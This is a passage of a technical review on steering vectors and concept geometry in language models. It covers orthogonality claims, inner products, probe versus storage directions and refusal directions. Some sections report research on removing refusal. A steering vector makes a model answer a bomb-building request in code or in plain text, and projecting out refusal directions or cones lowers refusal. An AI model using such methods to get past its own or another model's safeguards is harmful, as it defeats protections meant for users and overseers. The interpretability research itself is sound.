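With the trained vectors, the cosine between a parent category and "child minus parent" was close to zero throughout the noun and verb hierarchies. LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results for nouns. Park and colleagues also added the contrast between two parent categories to the context vector and measured how the log-odds between pairs of words changed. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over all pairs.

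| Contrast added | Change between the parent categories | Subcategories compared | Change between the subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | Mammal and reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | Crystal and food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | Athlete and player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

The subcategories hardly shift on average, but individual word pairs shift more. A change of 1.2 in the log-odds multiplies the odds of one word against another by about 3.3. The experiment also adds little to the measurement of angles, because no layers follow the intervention. Each change is therefore the inner product of the added vector with the difference between two output vectors, whatever the context. The researchers tested the vectors on the same words they had used to derive them.

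### Joy, sadness and nonsense

Golechha and colleagues ran Park and colleagues' code on categories that should not show the pattern. One set was emotions, including joy and sadness. Another contained five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects. They also ran a test that kept the real animal categories but replaced Gemma's output vectors with untrained random ones. Right angles appeared in all three tests.

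This objection is weakest for the emotions. Golechha and colleagues expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions because they are opposites. But under Park and colleagues' theory, joy words should have a projection of zero onto the sadness vector, as should any other words outside the sadness category. Golechha and colleagues also object that perpendicular opposites prevent steering both ways. Subtracting sadness would indeed not add joy, but one could add the difference between the two vectors instead.

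The objections based on nonsense categories and untrained vectors are harder to answer. The cosine between random vectors has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.022 in 2,048 dimensions. Whitening makes this baseline apply to the output vectors because it equalises their variance in every direction, so their participation ratio becomes 2,048 whatever it was before. The whitened vectors of two randomly chosen words are then typically about as close to perpendicular as two random vectors, in trained and untrained models alike.

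Golechha and colleagues explain the hierarchical pattern with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. They argue that six dimensions are enough for whitening to make all six output vectors perpendicular, and we can give each vector length one. We then invent categories, calling a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip".

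They represent bleggs by the sum a + b + c and lants by a. With these vectors, the inner product of "blegg" with "lant minus blegg" is 1 − 3 = −2, not zero as they state. The example does work with Park and colleagues' rule for lengths, which turns the sum into an average:

ℓ_blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and ℓ_lant = a

ℓ_blegg · ℓ_lant = 1/3

ℓ_blegg · ℓ_blegg = 3/9 = 1/3

The two inner products are equal, so ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 0. ℓ_blegg is also perpendicular to ℓ_lant − ℓ_nant, since 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. Hierarchical orthogonality therefore holds exactly even when the categories are meaningless. Subtracting the average of the six vectors, as whitening does, lowers both inner products by 1/6, so their difference is still zero.

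Gemma-2B has 125 tokens for every dimension, so its output vectors cannot all be perpendicular, and the relations hold only approximately for invented categories. The cause is still the overlap between categories, because every lant is also a blegg and the average for bleggs therefore includes every word in the average for lants. In an appendix, Park and colleagues reach the same conclusion by deriving hierarchical orthogonality for random vectors and any two nested lists of words.

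Park and colleagues also reported that the vectors for sibling categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Golechha and colleagues found such shapes for the nonsense categories too. A few points in thousands of dimensions nearly always form this kind of shape, so the shape alone is not evidence that the categories are meaningful.

### What survives shuffling

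Park and colleagues tried several controls of their own. The table gives the cosine between the parent and "child minus parent" in each case.

| Output vectors | Words used for each category | Parent | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | All | Real parent | Close to 0 |
| Trained | All | Random category | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled | All | Real parent | Close to 0 |
| Trained | Separate 70% samples | Real parent | Close to 0 |
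| Shuffled | Separate 70% samples | Real parent | About −0.2 |

The comparison with a random parent does not support their claim. If a child c and a random category r are perpendicular, then r · (c − r) = −‖r‖². When c and r have the same length, the cosine between r and c − r is −0.71, even if both vectors are random. In their survey, Lee and colleagues call this contrast largely trivial. They also accept that whitening can make random vectors nearly orthogonal even without causal separability. They do not discuss the test with separate samples.

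That test is the best reply to Golechha and colleagues. When the researchers use all the words, shuffled vectors still give right angles, which confirms the objection. When they draw a separate 70% sample for each category, the parent category's average no longer includes all of the child category's words. The trained vectors then still give right angles, but the shuffled ones don't. Park and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality reflects meaning.

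However, simple arithmetic predicts the −0.2. Suppose a parent category has 100 words with perpendicular vectors of length one, and a child category contains 40 of them. The average of 70 sampled parent words has a squared length of 1/70, or 0.0143. Its inner product with the child's average is only about 0.0100, because about 30% of the child's sampled words are missing from the parent's sample. Subtracting the squared length from the inner product gives a negative number, and the cosine is −0.21. For a child with 10 of the 100 words, the cosine would be about −0.10.

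The −0.2 therefore comes from sampling noise in the parent vector, which enters both sides of the comparison. The trained vectors don't show this effect because words in a real category share a large component that barely changes between samples. So the test does distinguish real categories from random ones, but it does so by detecting this shared component.

This shared component is the part of the finding that chance does not explain. The equation for hierarchical orthogonality is equivalent to ℓ_animal · ℓ_mammal = ‖ℓ_animal‖², which means that the "mammal" vector contains the whole "animal" vector. Chance can produce that overlap if the mammal words helped to define the animal vector, but not if the words are new. The held-out words, which are new, had projections close to 1 with the trained vectors and close to 0 with the shuffled ones. Siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" also had similar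 vectors in the trained model, but shuffling made them nearly perpendicular. There is therefore good evidence that related categories overlap and that the right angles come from subtracting the overlap.

Even a reliable right angle would not show that the subcategory is meaningful. The average of a random half of the animal words would be close to the average of all of them, and the small difference between the two would be mostly noise. Noise in 2,048 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given vector.

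### How stretching an axis changes an angle

When Park and colleagues repeated the test with the ordinary inner product, centring the output vectors but not whitening them, the cosines were no longer close to zero. They present this result as a reason to use the causal inner product, but we would also expect it if whitening caused the right angles. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, describe the dispute as being about which inner product supports the claim of orthogonality.

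The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. Stretching the first axis to twice its length turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their inner product is 4 − 1 = 3 and each has length √5, so the cosine of the angle between them is 3/5 and the angle is about 53°. The vectors still span the same plane, the new coordinates contain the same information as the old ones, and halving the first axis makes the vectors perpendicular again.

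Yao and colleagues consider all relabellings of the form h′ = Ah + t, with A invertible. These preserve the dimension of every subspace, whether one subspace contains another, and how many dimensions two subspaces share. They preserve angles, the overlap score and the participation ratio only if A is restricted to rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. They preserve lengths only if scaling is excluded too. A claim that a concept occupies a plane therefore depends on fewer assumptions than a claim that two such planes are perpendicular.

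Some claims of orthogonality are empty because the inner product can be chosen to make them true. Any 2,048 linearly independent vectors in 2,048 dimensions are mutually perpendicular under some inner product, so finding such an inner product for a few dozen concepts would show only that their vectors are linearly independent. Whitening avoids this problem because the covariance of the vocabulary fixes the inner product before anyone looks at the categories, though that inner product may not be the right one.

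Steering vectors and probes are also different kinds of object, because they change differently under a relabelling. A steering vector v is a displacement, so it becomes Av, as the activations do. A probe w is a rule for reading an activation, and it must become A⁻ᵀw to give the same readings as before. If we double the first axis, a steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1) and a probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). The cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.8, but the probe's response to the steering vector stays at 2.

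This response matters for side effects, which depend to first order on the inner product of one behaviour's readout direction with another's steering vector. Unlike the cosine between two steering vectors, this inner product is the same in all coordinates. Researchers nevertheless compare probe weights with steering vectors by cosine, or add probe weights to activations as if they were a displacement. Yao and colleagues point out that the cosine between probe weights and a steering vector can be meaningful once the inner product is fixed up to an overall scale. Using probe weights as a displacement requires fixing the scale as well.

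In some parts of a transformer, the ordinary inner product has no special status. An attention head computes its attention weights from inner products between query and key vectors. In standard dot-product attention, we could multiply all of a head's queries by an invertible matrix and its keys by the inverse transpose without changing the model's outputs. Cosines between keys can change under this transformation, so they reflect a choice of coordinates rather than what the model does. The same freedom does not extend to the residual stream, where the normalisation layers compute ordinary lengths, which gives some justification for using the ordinary inner product there.

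The right causal inner product is less clear for the middle layers, where engineers usually steer. Whitening with the output vectors applies only to the last layer, and Park and colleagues leave the internal layers as an open question. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* still listed this as future work in 2026. In the tests described later, which covered dozens of behaviours, whitened cosines did not predict side effects.

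### Storing a feature and reading it

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show how far apart a feature's storage direction and its probe direction can be. Like Elhage and colleagues, they write an activation as a sum of storage vectors a, each multiplied by its feature's value, here between −1 and 1. Each feature also has a probe b. As in the earlier example of two features 60° apart, the probes can read the features separately even if the storage vectors are not perpendicular, provided each probe's inner product is close to 1 with its own feature's storage vector and close to 0 with all the others.

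Their theorem takes this to an extreme. Start with perpendicular vectors c₁, c₂ and so on, one for each feature, and two further perpendicular vectors p and q, all of length one. Then define

aᵢ = cᵢ + 3p and bᵢ = cᵢ + 3q

Every probe reads its own feature exactly, since aᵢ · bᵢ = 1, and the other features don't affect its reading, since aᵢ · bⱼ = 0. But all these vectors have length √10, so the cosine between a feature's storage vector and its probe is 1/10, an angle of 84°. The cosine between any two storage vectors is 9/10, an angle of 26°. Replacing 3 with a larger number brings the first cosine as close to 0 as we like and the second as close to 1.

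Garg and colleagues prove that nearly perpendicular starting vectors are enough, so the arrangement also works under superposition. If at most k of m features are active at once, the number of dimensions required grows in proportion to k² log m. Sparse autoencoders learn one set of weights for detecting a feature and another for writing it back, and researchers have been unsure which set gives the feature's true direction. Garg and colleagues use the theorem to argue that a feature has both a probe direction and a storage direction, which can differ.

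In this example, adding a₁ raises the first reading by 1 and leaves every other reading unchanged, provided that later layers use the probes b. This holds even when two storage vectors have a cosine of 0.9, although most people would probably expect steering one feature to change the other in that case.

Such arrangements require long vectors. If no storage vector or probe is longer than L, and no reading is off by more than ε, Garg and colleagues show that

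cos(aᵢ, bᵢ) ≥ (1 − ε)/L²

In the example, L² is 10 and ε is 0, so the cosine of 0.1 is the lowest the bound allows. As L approaches 1 and ε approaches 0, each feature's storage and probe directions converge, and different features become perpendicular. But the bound loosens quickly as L grows. With L = 1.1 and no error, the storage and probe directions can be up to 34° apart, and the corresponding bound allows a cosine of up to 0.56 between two different storage vectors.

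Training may favour short vectors, since a probe of length √10 responds about three times as strongly to random noise as a probe of length one. This is a guess about language models, and the theorem does not depend on it. One would have to measure the lengths of both kinds of vector, or the probes' responses, to infer from perpendicular storage directions that features are read independently.

### Controls for a claim of orthogonality

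A convincing claim that a model represents two concepts orthogonally would need the following controls:

1. **State the layer and the inner product, and repeat the measurement with another reasonable inner product.** If the angle appears only after whitening, whitening may have produced it.
2. **Run the whole procedure on shuffled vectors or shuffled labels.** The 1/√d rule accounts for high dimensions but not for right angles that come from the estimation method, such as those between nested averages.
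3. **Use separate examples for vectors that will be compared.** If the same vector enters both sides, as the parent does in "child minus parent", estimate it twice from different words.
4. **Include meaningless concepts of the same size.** For a hierarchy, these should include random subsets of a real category as well as lists of unrelated words.
5. **Include concepts that ought to overlap.** If "mammal" and "bird" came out as perpendicular as "mammal" and "teapot", the method would be unable to detect relatedness.
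6. **For claims about steering, change one concept and measure the other.** The intervention should come before the last layer, so that the result also depends on how the rest of the network responds.

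## Eight hundred orthogonal vectors that all produce code

Controls like these guard against orthogonality created by the method, but even genuinely orthogonal vectors can control the same behaviour. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a blog post from July 2024, Jacob G-W described more than 800 mutually orthogonal steering vectors for one small language model, all of which make it write code.

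### Finding the vectors

The model is Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, which has a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. Jacob G-W began with the method from *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, or MELBO, which searches for steering vectors without a target behaviour. It adds a vector of fixed length at an early layer and adjusts it until the activations at a later layer change as much as possible. Here the early layer was 8, the later one was 16 and the length was 7. In simplified form, the search is

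maximise ‖h₁₆(v) − h₁₆(0)‖, subject to ‖v‖ = 7

where h₁₆(v) stands for the activations at layer 16 when v is added at layer 8. The reasoning behind MELBO is that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length probably points along something the later layers use. Random vectors of the same length typically do no more than reword the model's answer. The MELBO post also recommends making each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones, as an efficient way to find different behaviours.

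Jacob G-W looked for perpendicular vectors with the same behaviour instead. One MELBO vector made the model answer in Python code. The search for further vectors went as follows:

1. Add a new vector at layer 8, run the model on a prompt and average the layer-16 activations over the tokens.
2. Adjust the new vector to bring this average closer to the one that the first vector produces.
3. After every adjustment, remove any component along the first vector or along the others found so far.
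4. When the training steps run out, keep the vector and start on the next.

This produced 1,558 vectors before the remaining ones shrank to zero. The test prompt asked how to build a bomb, which the model normally refuses to answer. With the first vector added, the model wrote a Python class called "Bomb" instead. Hundreds of the later vectors had much the same effect, although the 893rd gave something like JavaScript. The vectors became less reliable from the late 800s onward. After about the 1,030th vector, most outputs were refusals or answers to the harmful request, and after the 1,300th nearly all were refusals.

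Jacob G-W also compared the model's next-token probabilities under each vector with those under the first. The KL divergence stayed close to zero for about 700 vectors. The coding behaviour carried over to other types of prompt. Two other searches, one starting from a vector for talking like an alien and the other from a vector for posing science problems, seem to have found about 800 vectors each.

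Unlike the first coding vector, the later ones have a length of about 20. When Jacob G-W shortened some of them to 7, the model refused as usual.

### Small shares of one direction

Perhaps there is a single "true" coding direction, and every vector works because a small part of it points that way. Commenters on the post proposed this, and one of them first guessed that a cosine of about 0.3 with the true direction might be enough. But perpendicular vectors have to share a limited budget. If u₁, u₂ and so on are perpendicular unit vectors and d is any other unit vector, Bessel's inequality states that

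(u₁ · d)² + (u₂ · d)² + (u₃ · d)² + … ≤ 1

The terms on the left are the squares of some of d's coordinates, and the squares of all its coordinates sum to one. Since 0.3² is 0.09, at most 11 perpendicular vectors can have a cosine of 0.3 with the same direction. For 800 vectors, the average squared cosine is at most 1/800, so the root-mean-square cosine is at most 0.035. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions already has a typical cosine of 0.022 with each of them.

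The later vectors are longer, which could make up for such small cosines. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has a component of 0.7 along the true direction. If 0.7 is enough to produce code, the first vector, which has length 7, needs a cosine of only 0.1. So the shared-direction account is consistent with the lengths, but it has two awkward consequences.

First, steering along the true direction should work at a length of 0.7, a tenth of the length that MELBO used. MELBO searches for the largest effect at a given length, so it should have tended to find a direction this potent, although the search can get stuck before finding the best answer. Second, a random vector of length 20 has a component along the true direction with a standard deviation of 0.44. That component would exceed 0.7, and so should make the model write code, about once in 18 attempts. Jacob G-W does not report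 trying this.

### What happens to the averages

Averaging the vectors is a more direct test. If each vector has the same component along the true direction, their average keeps that component while the unrelated parts partly cancel, so it should work at least as well as the individual vectors. But when Jacob G-W averaged the first 20 vectors, the model gave an ordinary refusal. With the average of the first three, it answered the harmful request without code, and with the average of the first two, it sometimes wrote code and sometimes refused.

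A commenter pointed out that averaging also shortens the vectors. The average of n perpendicular vectors of length 20 has length 20/√n, which is 4.5 for n = 20, and individual vectors already fail at length 7. When Jacob G-W multiplied the averages by √n to restore the original length, they produced code again.

The commenter's point explains the failures only if total length matters. In the shared-direction account it does not, because the effect depends only on the component along the true direction, which averaging does not change. The results fit better if the effect grows with the square of the vector's length within the space that the coding vectors span. The table compares the two accounts, with the effect of a single vector of length 20 set to 1.

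| Vector added | Predicted effect, one shared direction | Predicted effect, squared length | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, length 20 | 1 | 1 | Code |
| Average of the first two | 1 | 0.5 | Code or refusal |
| Average of the first three | 1 | 0.33 | Harmful answer, no code |
| One vector, shortened to 7 | 0.35 | 0.12 | Refusal |
| Average of the first 20 | 1 | 0.05 | Refusal |
| Average of the first 20, restored to length 20 | 4.5 | 1 | Code |

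The squared-length rule is only an illustration, and other curved responses would fit as well. It also cannot fully explain the results, because the first vector works at length 7 and so must be more potent than the others. Its most distinctive prediction is that subtracting a coding vector should work as well as adding it. The table contains few outputs, and most come from a single prompt. Still, the refusal after averaging 20 vectors is hard to reconcile with a single direction and a proportional response.

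### Perpendicular inputs with similar results

Another commenter argued that the result was unsurprising, because layers 9 to 16 compute a nonlinear function that need not keep perpendicular inputs perpendicular. To test this, the commenter gave the model a question about feeding a cat, added each coding vector in turn and compared the activations at layer 16. The activations under the first vector had high cosine similarity to those under the other coding vectors. The similarity was lower for the last vectors in the sequence, which also produce code less reliably, and lower still for random vectors.

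This confirms that the coding vectors have a similar effect on a prompt the search did not use. On the original prompt, the similarity was guaranteed because the search trained the vectors to match the first one's effect at layer 16.

The evidence that nonlinearity is responsible comes mainly from the averaging experiment. The comparison does not establish it, because a linear function can also send perpendicular inputs to the same output. If the later layers added two coordinates together, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both give 1. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), would also give 1, but the coding vectors' averages do not behave this way.

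A linear approximation may be enough to find the first vector. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026) computes steering vectors from the derivatives of a later layer's activations with respect to an earlier layer's. These vectors affect the model's logits in much the same way as the ones MELBO finds.

These results don't show whether the model itself uses the 800 directions when it writes code. One possibility Jacob G-W considered is that the model might store many copies of a common concept like code, so that it can always use one that interferes little with whatever else is active. Rarer concepts should then have fewer working vectors. The alien and science-problem searches seemed to support this at first, but the later count of about 800 for each weakens the argument. Jacob G-W also doubted that a model would need 800 copies of anything.

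The vectors may instead be adversarial, meaning that they exploit how later layers respond to activations that never occur naturally. Their unusual length fits this explanation. Their success on other prompts is some evidence against it, though adversarial vectors might also work on many prompts. Jacob G-W suggested testing this by letting the model write code without steering and checking whether any of the vectors are strongly present in its activations.

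### Directions that later layers ignore

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general argument that behaviour cannot single out one steering vector. Let J be the matrix of slopes that relates each of the model's output logits to each coordinate of the activation at the steered layer. To first order, adding αv changes the logits by αJv, just as it changes a behaviour's score by α g_B · v. The null space of J is the set of vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, so small steps along them leave the logits unchanged. For any such v₀,

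J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Adding v and adding v + v₀ therefore have the same effect to first order, so we cannot determine from the outputs which of the two is the model's own direction. Vectors with the same first-order effect can even be perpendicular to each other, as v + v₀ and v − v₀ are when v₀ is perpendicular to v and has the same length.

The proof assumes that the network is smooth enough for a linear approximation, that the prompts are varied, and that at least some directions affect the output. It also needs J to have a nonzero null space, which these assumptions don't guarantee. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each dimension, so it has far more rows than columns and need not map any nonzero direction to zero. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and v₀ must be in its null space every time. The argument is correct when these conditions hold,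 but in a real model it probably holds only approximately, for directions that weakly affect the later layers.

Even with a large null space, the argument does not explain the coding vectors. If 800 perpendicular vectors of length 20 all have the same value of Jv, then so does their average, which has a length of only 0.7. Bessel's inequality led to the same requirement for a shared direction, and the averaging experiment is evidence against it here too.

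To estimate the size of the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions along which the activations vary appreciably. They found 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They treat the remaining directions as having no effect on the output, but acknowledge they have not checked this against J. Pushing activations along a direction in which they normally vary little could still have a strong effect.

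### Same trait score, different logits

Venkatesh and Kurapath's main experiment covers five traits, including formality, politeness and truthfulness. For each trait, they computed a difference-in-means vector v from 50 pairs of prompts. They steered the model with v alone and with v plus a random perpendicular vector of length one, and used classifiers to score the outputs on 100 other prompts. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of the scores, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. The average d was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Sampling noise alone would give about 0.11 if the two sets of scores were independent.

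The addition made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence for a null space. The added vector may have been too small to matter. The paper does not give the length of v, but if it is 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length one turns v by less than 6°. A random vector would also be nearly perpendicular to the readout direction for politeness, so it would hardly change the politeness score even if the later layers responded equally to every direction.

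An appendix reports a test in which the added perpendicular vector is as long as v. In Qwen, steering with the politeness vector changed the next-token logits by a distance of 53.1, and adding the perpendicular vector changed them by a further 53.0. Across all traits and both models, the further change was between 54% and 105% of the original change, so these perpendicular vectors are not in the null space.

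Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the logits even further than adding a perpendicular vector to v. Adding the perpendicular vector moved them 0.47 to 0.73 times as far. But replacing v removes it as well as adding something new. Two perpendicular vectors of length L are 1.41L apart, so we would expect a ratio of 0.71 if all directions mattered equally. All five of Qwen's ratios are between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's are mostly lower, largely because v had more effect in Llama than the perpendicular vector did.

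Another experiment compared v with the direction along which the activations from the same prompts vary most. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet Cohen's d between the resulting outputs stayed below 0.27. So quite different vectors can give similar trait scores, although two vectors with little effect on the trait would too. However, when the researchers tested v with and without a perpendicular addition on different kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisier classifier scores, but Cohen's d already divides by the spread of the scores.

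The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than the theorem. Many vectors can produce about the same amount of politeness but outputs that differ in other ways, so a politeness score can't identify the model's own politeness direction. Two vectors that work equally well for politeness may also have different side effects.

### Training one orthogonal vector after another

The coding experiment rewarded each new vector for copying the first. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (September 2026), Cai, Cao and colleagues instead trained each new vector on the task itself. They first used reinforcement learning to improve a language model on questions with checkable answers. They then froze the original model's weights and trained steering vectors to make it imitate the improved model. Each of 16 layers had one vector, which was the same for every input and token. On most tasks,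 these vectors recovered more than 85% of the improvement.

The researchers then trained a second set of vectors, each perpendicular to the first vector at its layer, then a third set perpendicular to both, and so on. They switched on only one set at a time. On a science benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 67.5% with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth. Later sets generally did worse than earlier ones, but the decline was smaller in larger models.

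Eight orthogonal vectors are much easier to explain than 800. By Bessel's inequality, eight orthogonal vectors can each have a cosine of 0.35 with a single direction, and training could make them longer. The results are therefore compatible with one or several underlying directions per layer.

Cai, Cao and colleagues show how this can happen even when there is only one thing to learn. Suppose the ideal change to the activation is μ, and the error after adding v instead is

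(v − μ)ᵀG(v − μ)

where the matrix G describes how strongly the output responds to each direction. If it responds equally to all directions, the best first vector is μ, and the best vector perpendicular to μ is zero. If the response is uneven, a perpendicular vector can still help. They take μ = (1, 0) and let G have rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Doing nothing leaves an error of 2, and adding (1, 0) removes it completely. A perpendicular vector has the form (0, z) and leaves an error of

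2 − 2z + z²

which is smallest at z = 1, where it equals 1. The vector (0, 1) therefore removes half of the error, although it is perpendicular to the only change that was needed. It works because the output responds to the two coordinates in overlapping ways. Cai, Cao and colleagues accordingly warn against counting useful perpendicular vectors to find out how many separate components a behaviour has.

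Their measurements also cast doubt on the idea that directions with little natural variation have no effect. The trained steering vectors had only 1% to 2% of their squared length in the 10% of dimensions along which the model's activations vary most, whereas a random vector would have 10%. Vectors confined to the 30% of dimensions with the most variation hardly improved accuracy. The steering that worked thus relied on directions that Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate would mostly assign to the null space. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this is not a direct refutation, but it shows why one has to measure how the later layers respond.

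Angles between steering vectors are sometimes informative. Cai, Cao and colleagues used the same procedure to train separate vectors for physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. The more closely two topics' vectors aligned, the more training on one topic helped with the other (R² = 0.91), though the study compared only six pairs of topics. The result suggests that a comparison is more meaningful when both vectors come from the same procedure and the researchers check the angles against behaviour.

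### When the vectors are free to agree

The coding vectors and the sequential ones are perpendicular because the researchers forced them to be, but vectors with the same function can also point in very different directions without that constraint. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that have to learn what a codename stands for, for example that "City 12345" means London. Adding a steering vector to the last token of the codename can supply the meaning. A natural choice for this vector is the average activation for "London" minus the activation for the codename, which works well in early layers. Yet the trained steering vectors had very low cosine similarity with this difference. In a version of the task with codenames for mathematical functions, vectors trained from different random starting points also had low cosine similarity with one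 another.

Even difference-in-means vectors depend on how researchers phrase the examples. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven types of prompt for extracting them. All seven produced vectors that changed the behaviour as intended on average, and no type was clearly best, but the vectors often pointed in different directions.

Two vectors for the same behaviour can have a cosine of zero, so a small cosine between a "refusal" vector and a "sycophancy" vector is poor evidence that they control different behaviours. Successful steering also doesn't show that a vector is the model's own representation of the behaviour. Supporting that claim requires finding the vector in the model's activations when the behaviour occurs naturally, and showing that removing it weakens the behaviour. The readout direction is less ambiguous because the gradient is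 unique for a given prompt and behaviour score, no matter how many steering vectors have the same inner product with it.

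## Refusal and the number of directions behind it

Researchers have probably studied the directions behind refusal more than those behind any other behaviour. They described refusal with a single direction in 2024, with cones of several directions in 2025, and by 2026 with different numbers of directions for different kinds of refusal. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because controlling refusal may not require every direction that can control it.

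### The single direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reports a vector that controls refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models, which range from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each vector is the model's average activation on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones. Adding the vector made the model refuse more often, and projecting it out made the model refuse less often. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues call the result an "existence proof", so other directions may also control refusal.

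They also cautioned that the vector's meaning is unclear. It comes from comparing two kinds of request rather than refusals with answers, so it may represent harm or danger and affect refusal only indirectly. Intervening on it also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while most other benchmark scores hardly changed.

Safety training may explain why so much of refusal lies along one line. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, compared the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before and after extra safety training. At each layer they fitted a linear map:

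h_after ≈ W h_before + b

If training did nothing to the activations beyond adding a constant shift b, W would be the identity matrix I. The singular vectors of W − I therefore give perpendicular directions, ranked by how much training changed the activations along them. After supervised safety training, a single direction accounted for most of the change in each of the first ten layers, and the number of directions needed to account for most of it peaked around layer 20.

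In the later layers, the largest direction predicted refusal well. Smaller ones responded to features such as fictional framing or role-play, and some of these strengthened or weakened the largest direction later in the network. Pan and colleagues also found directions that predicted refusal but had a cosine near zero with an ordinary refusal probe. They conclude that the probe combines several features. Their own directions are singular vectors, which are always perpendicular, so the right angles between them are not evidence for this conclusion.

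Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces the concentration of refusal in few directions to the wording of the training examples. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, refusals that began with the same few words changed the activations in similar directions. More varied openings made refusal harder to remove and could raise the stable rank of these changes. Stable rank is the total squared size of the changes divided by the part along their largest direction. The number of refusal directions may depend partly on how developers phrase the refusals they train on.

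### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They call such a region a concept cone. It consists of all the non-negative mixtures of N perpendicular unit vectors:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

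With two basis vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. A full subspace would not work because it would also contain −b₁, which should have the opposite effect of b₁.

To find a cone, the researchers started from random vectors and adjusted them by gradient descent, rewarding control over refusal and penalising changes to the answers on harmless prompts. They scored random mixtures of the basis vectors as well as the basis vectors themselves, and made the basis perpendicular again after every adjustment. The right angles were imposed, as with the coding vectors, and the researchers found that directions can satisfy this constraint and still control refusal.

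Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Control became less reliable as they added dimensions. It deteriorated markedly at five dimensions in Gemma 2 2B, and it deteriorated faster in smaller Qwen models than in larger ones. They suggest that wider models have more room, since the residual stream has 1,536 dimensions in the smallest Qwen model and 5,120 in the largest. But 1,536 dimensions are more than enough for five perpendicular vectors, so the limit seems more likely to be the number of directions the later layers respond to.

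A five-dimensional cone, like the eight vectors trained in sequence, does not rule out a single underlying direction. The direction d midway between the five basis vectors has a cosine of 0.45 with each of them and a higher cosine with every other direction in the cone. If the later layers responded only to d, adding any vector from the cone would still increase refusal.

Removing a direction is a better test. If the model stored and read refusal along d alone, projecting out b₁ would remove only 0.45², or about a fifth, of the signal. If removing each basis vector on its own has a large effect, then either losing a fifth of the signal is enough to change the model's answer or more than one direction is involved. Different directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone also worked best on different prompts, which is some evidence that more than one direction is involved.

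### Removing one direction and measuring another

To test whether perpendicular refusal directions work independently, Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction r perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector v. They ran the model on 128 harmful instructions while removing one of the directions, and measured the cosine between the last token's activation and the other direction at each layer. Projecting out one direction does not itself change the component along the other, so any change has to come from the layers that follow. Removing r made v weaker in the later layers, and removing v also made r weaker. In further models, removing r again had a strong effect on v.

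Removing one direction from an activation can change the component along a perpendicular direction in later layers. Suppose r and v are perpendicular, an activation has a component of 2 along r and 1 along v, and the next layer adds the component along r to the component along v. The component along v normally becomes 3, but if we remove r first, it stays at 1.

Removing part of an activation shortens it. The shortening alone raises any positive cosine between the activation and a direction perpendicular to the removed part. The cosines in this experiment fell, so the shortening cannot explain the result.

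*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a similar dependence between refusal and a direction for a compliant persona. The cosine between the two directions was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, and steering towards the persona reduced refusal. The paper calls the directions approximately orthogonal and concludes that direct cancellation cannot explain the effect. That conclusion is too strong, because at a cosine of −0.28, adding a vector of length 10 along the persona direction moves the activation by −2.8 along the refusal direction. Cosines with a random direction stayed below 0.045, so the overlap is not due to chance. Direct cancellation could explain part of the effect, and later layers could explain the rest.

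### Representational independence

Wollschläger and colleagues propose a stricter condition than a right angle. Two directions r and v are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

cos(h, r) = cos(h₋ᵥ, r) and cos(h, v) = cos(h₋ᵣ, v)

Here h is the activation in a normal run, and h₋ᵥ is the activation at the same layer after projecting v out at that layer and every earlier one. So removing either direction must not change how strongly the model expresses the other.

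This condition largely implies that r and v are orthogonal, because if they were not, removing v would immediately change the component along r of any activation that had a component along v. The condition also covers the effects of later layers, including nonlinear effects, which cannot be determined from the angle between the two vectors.

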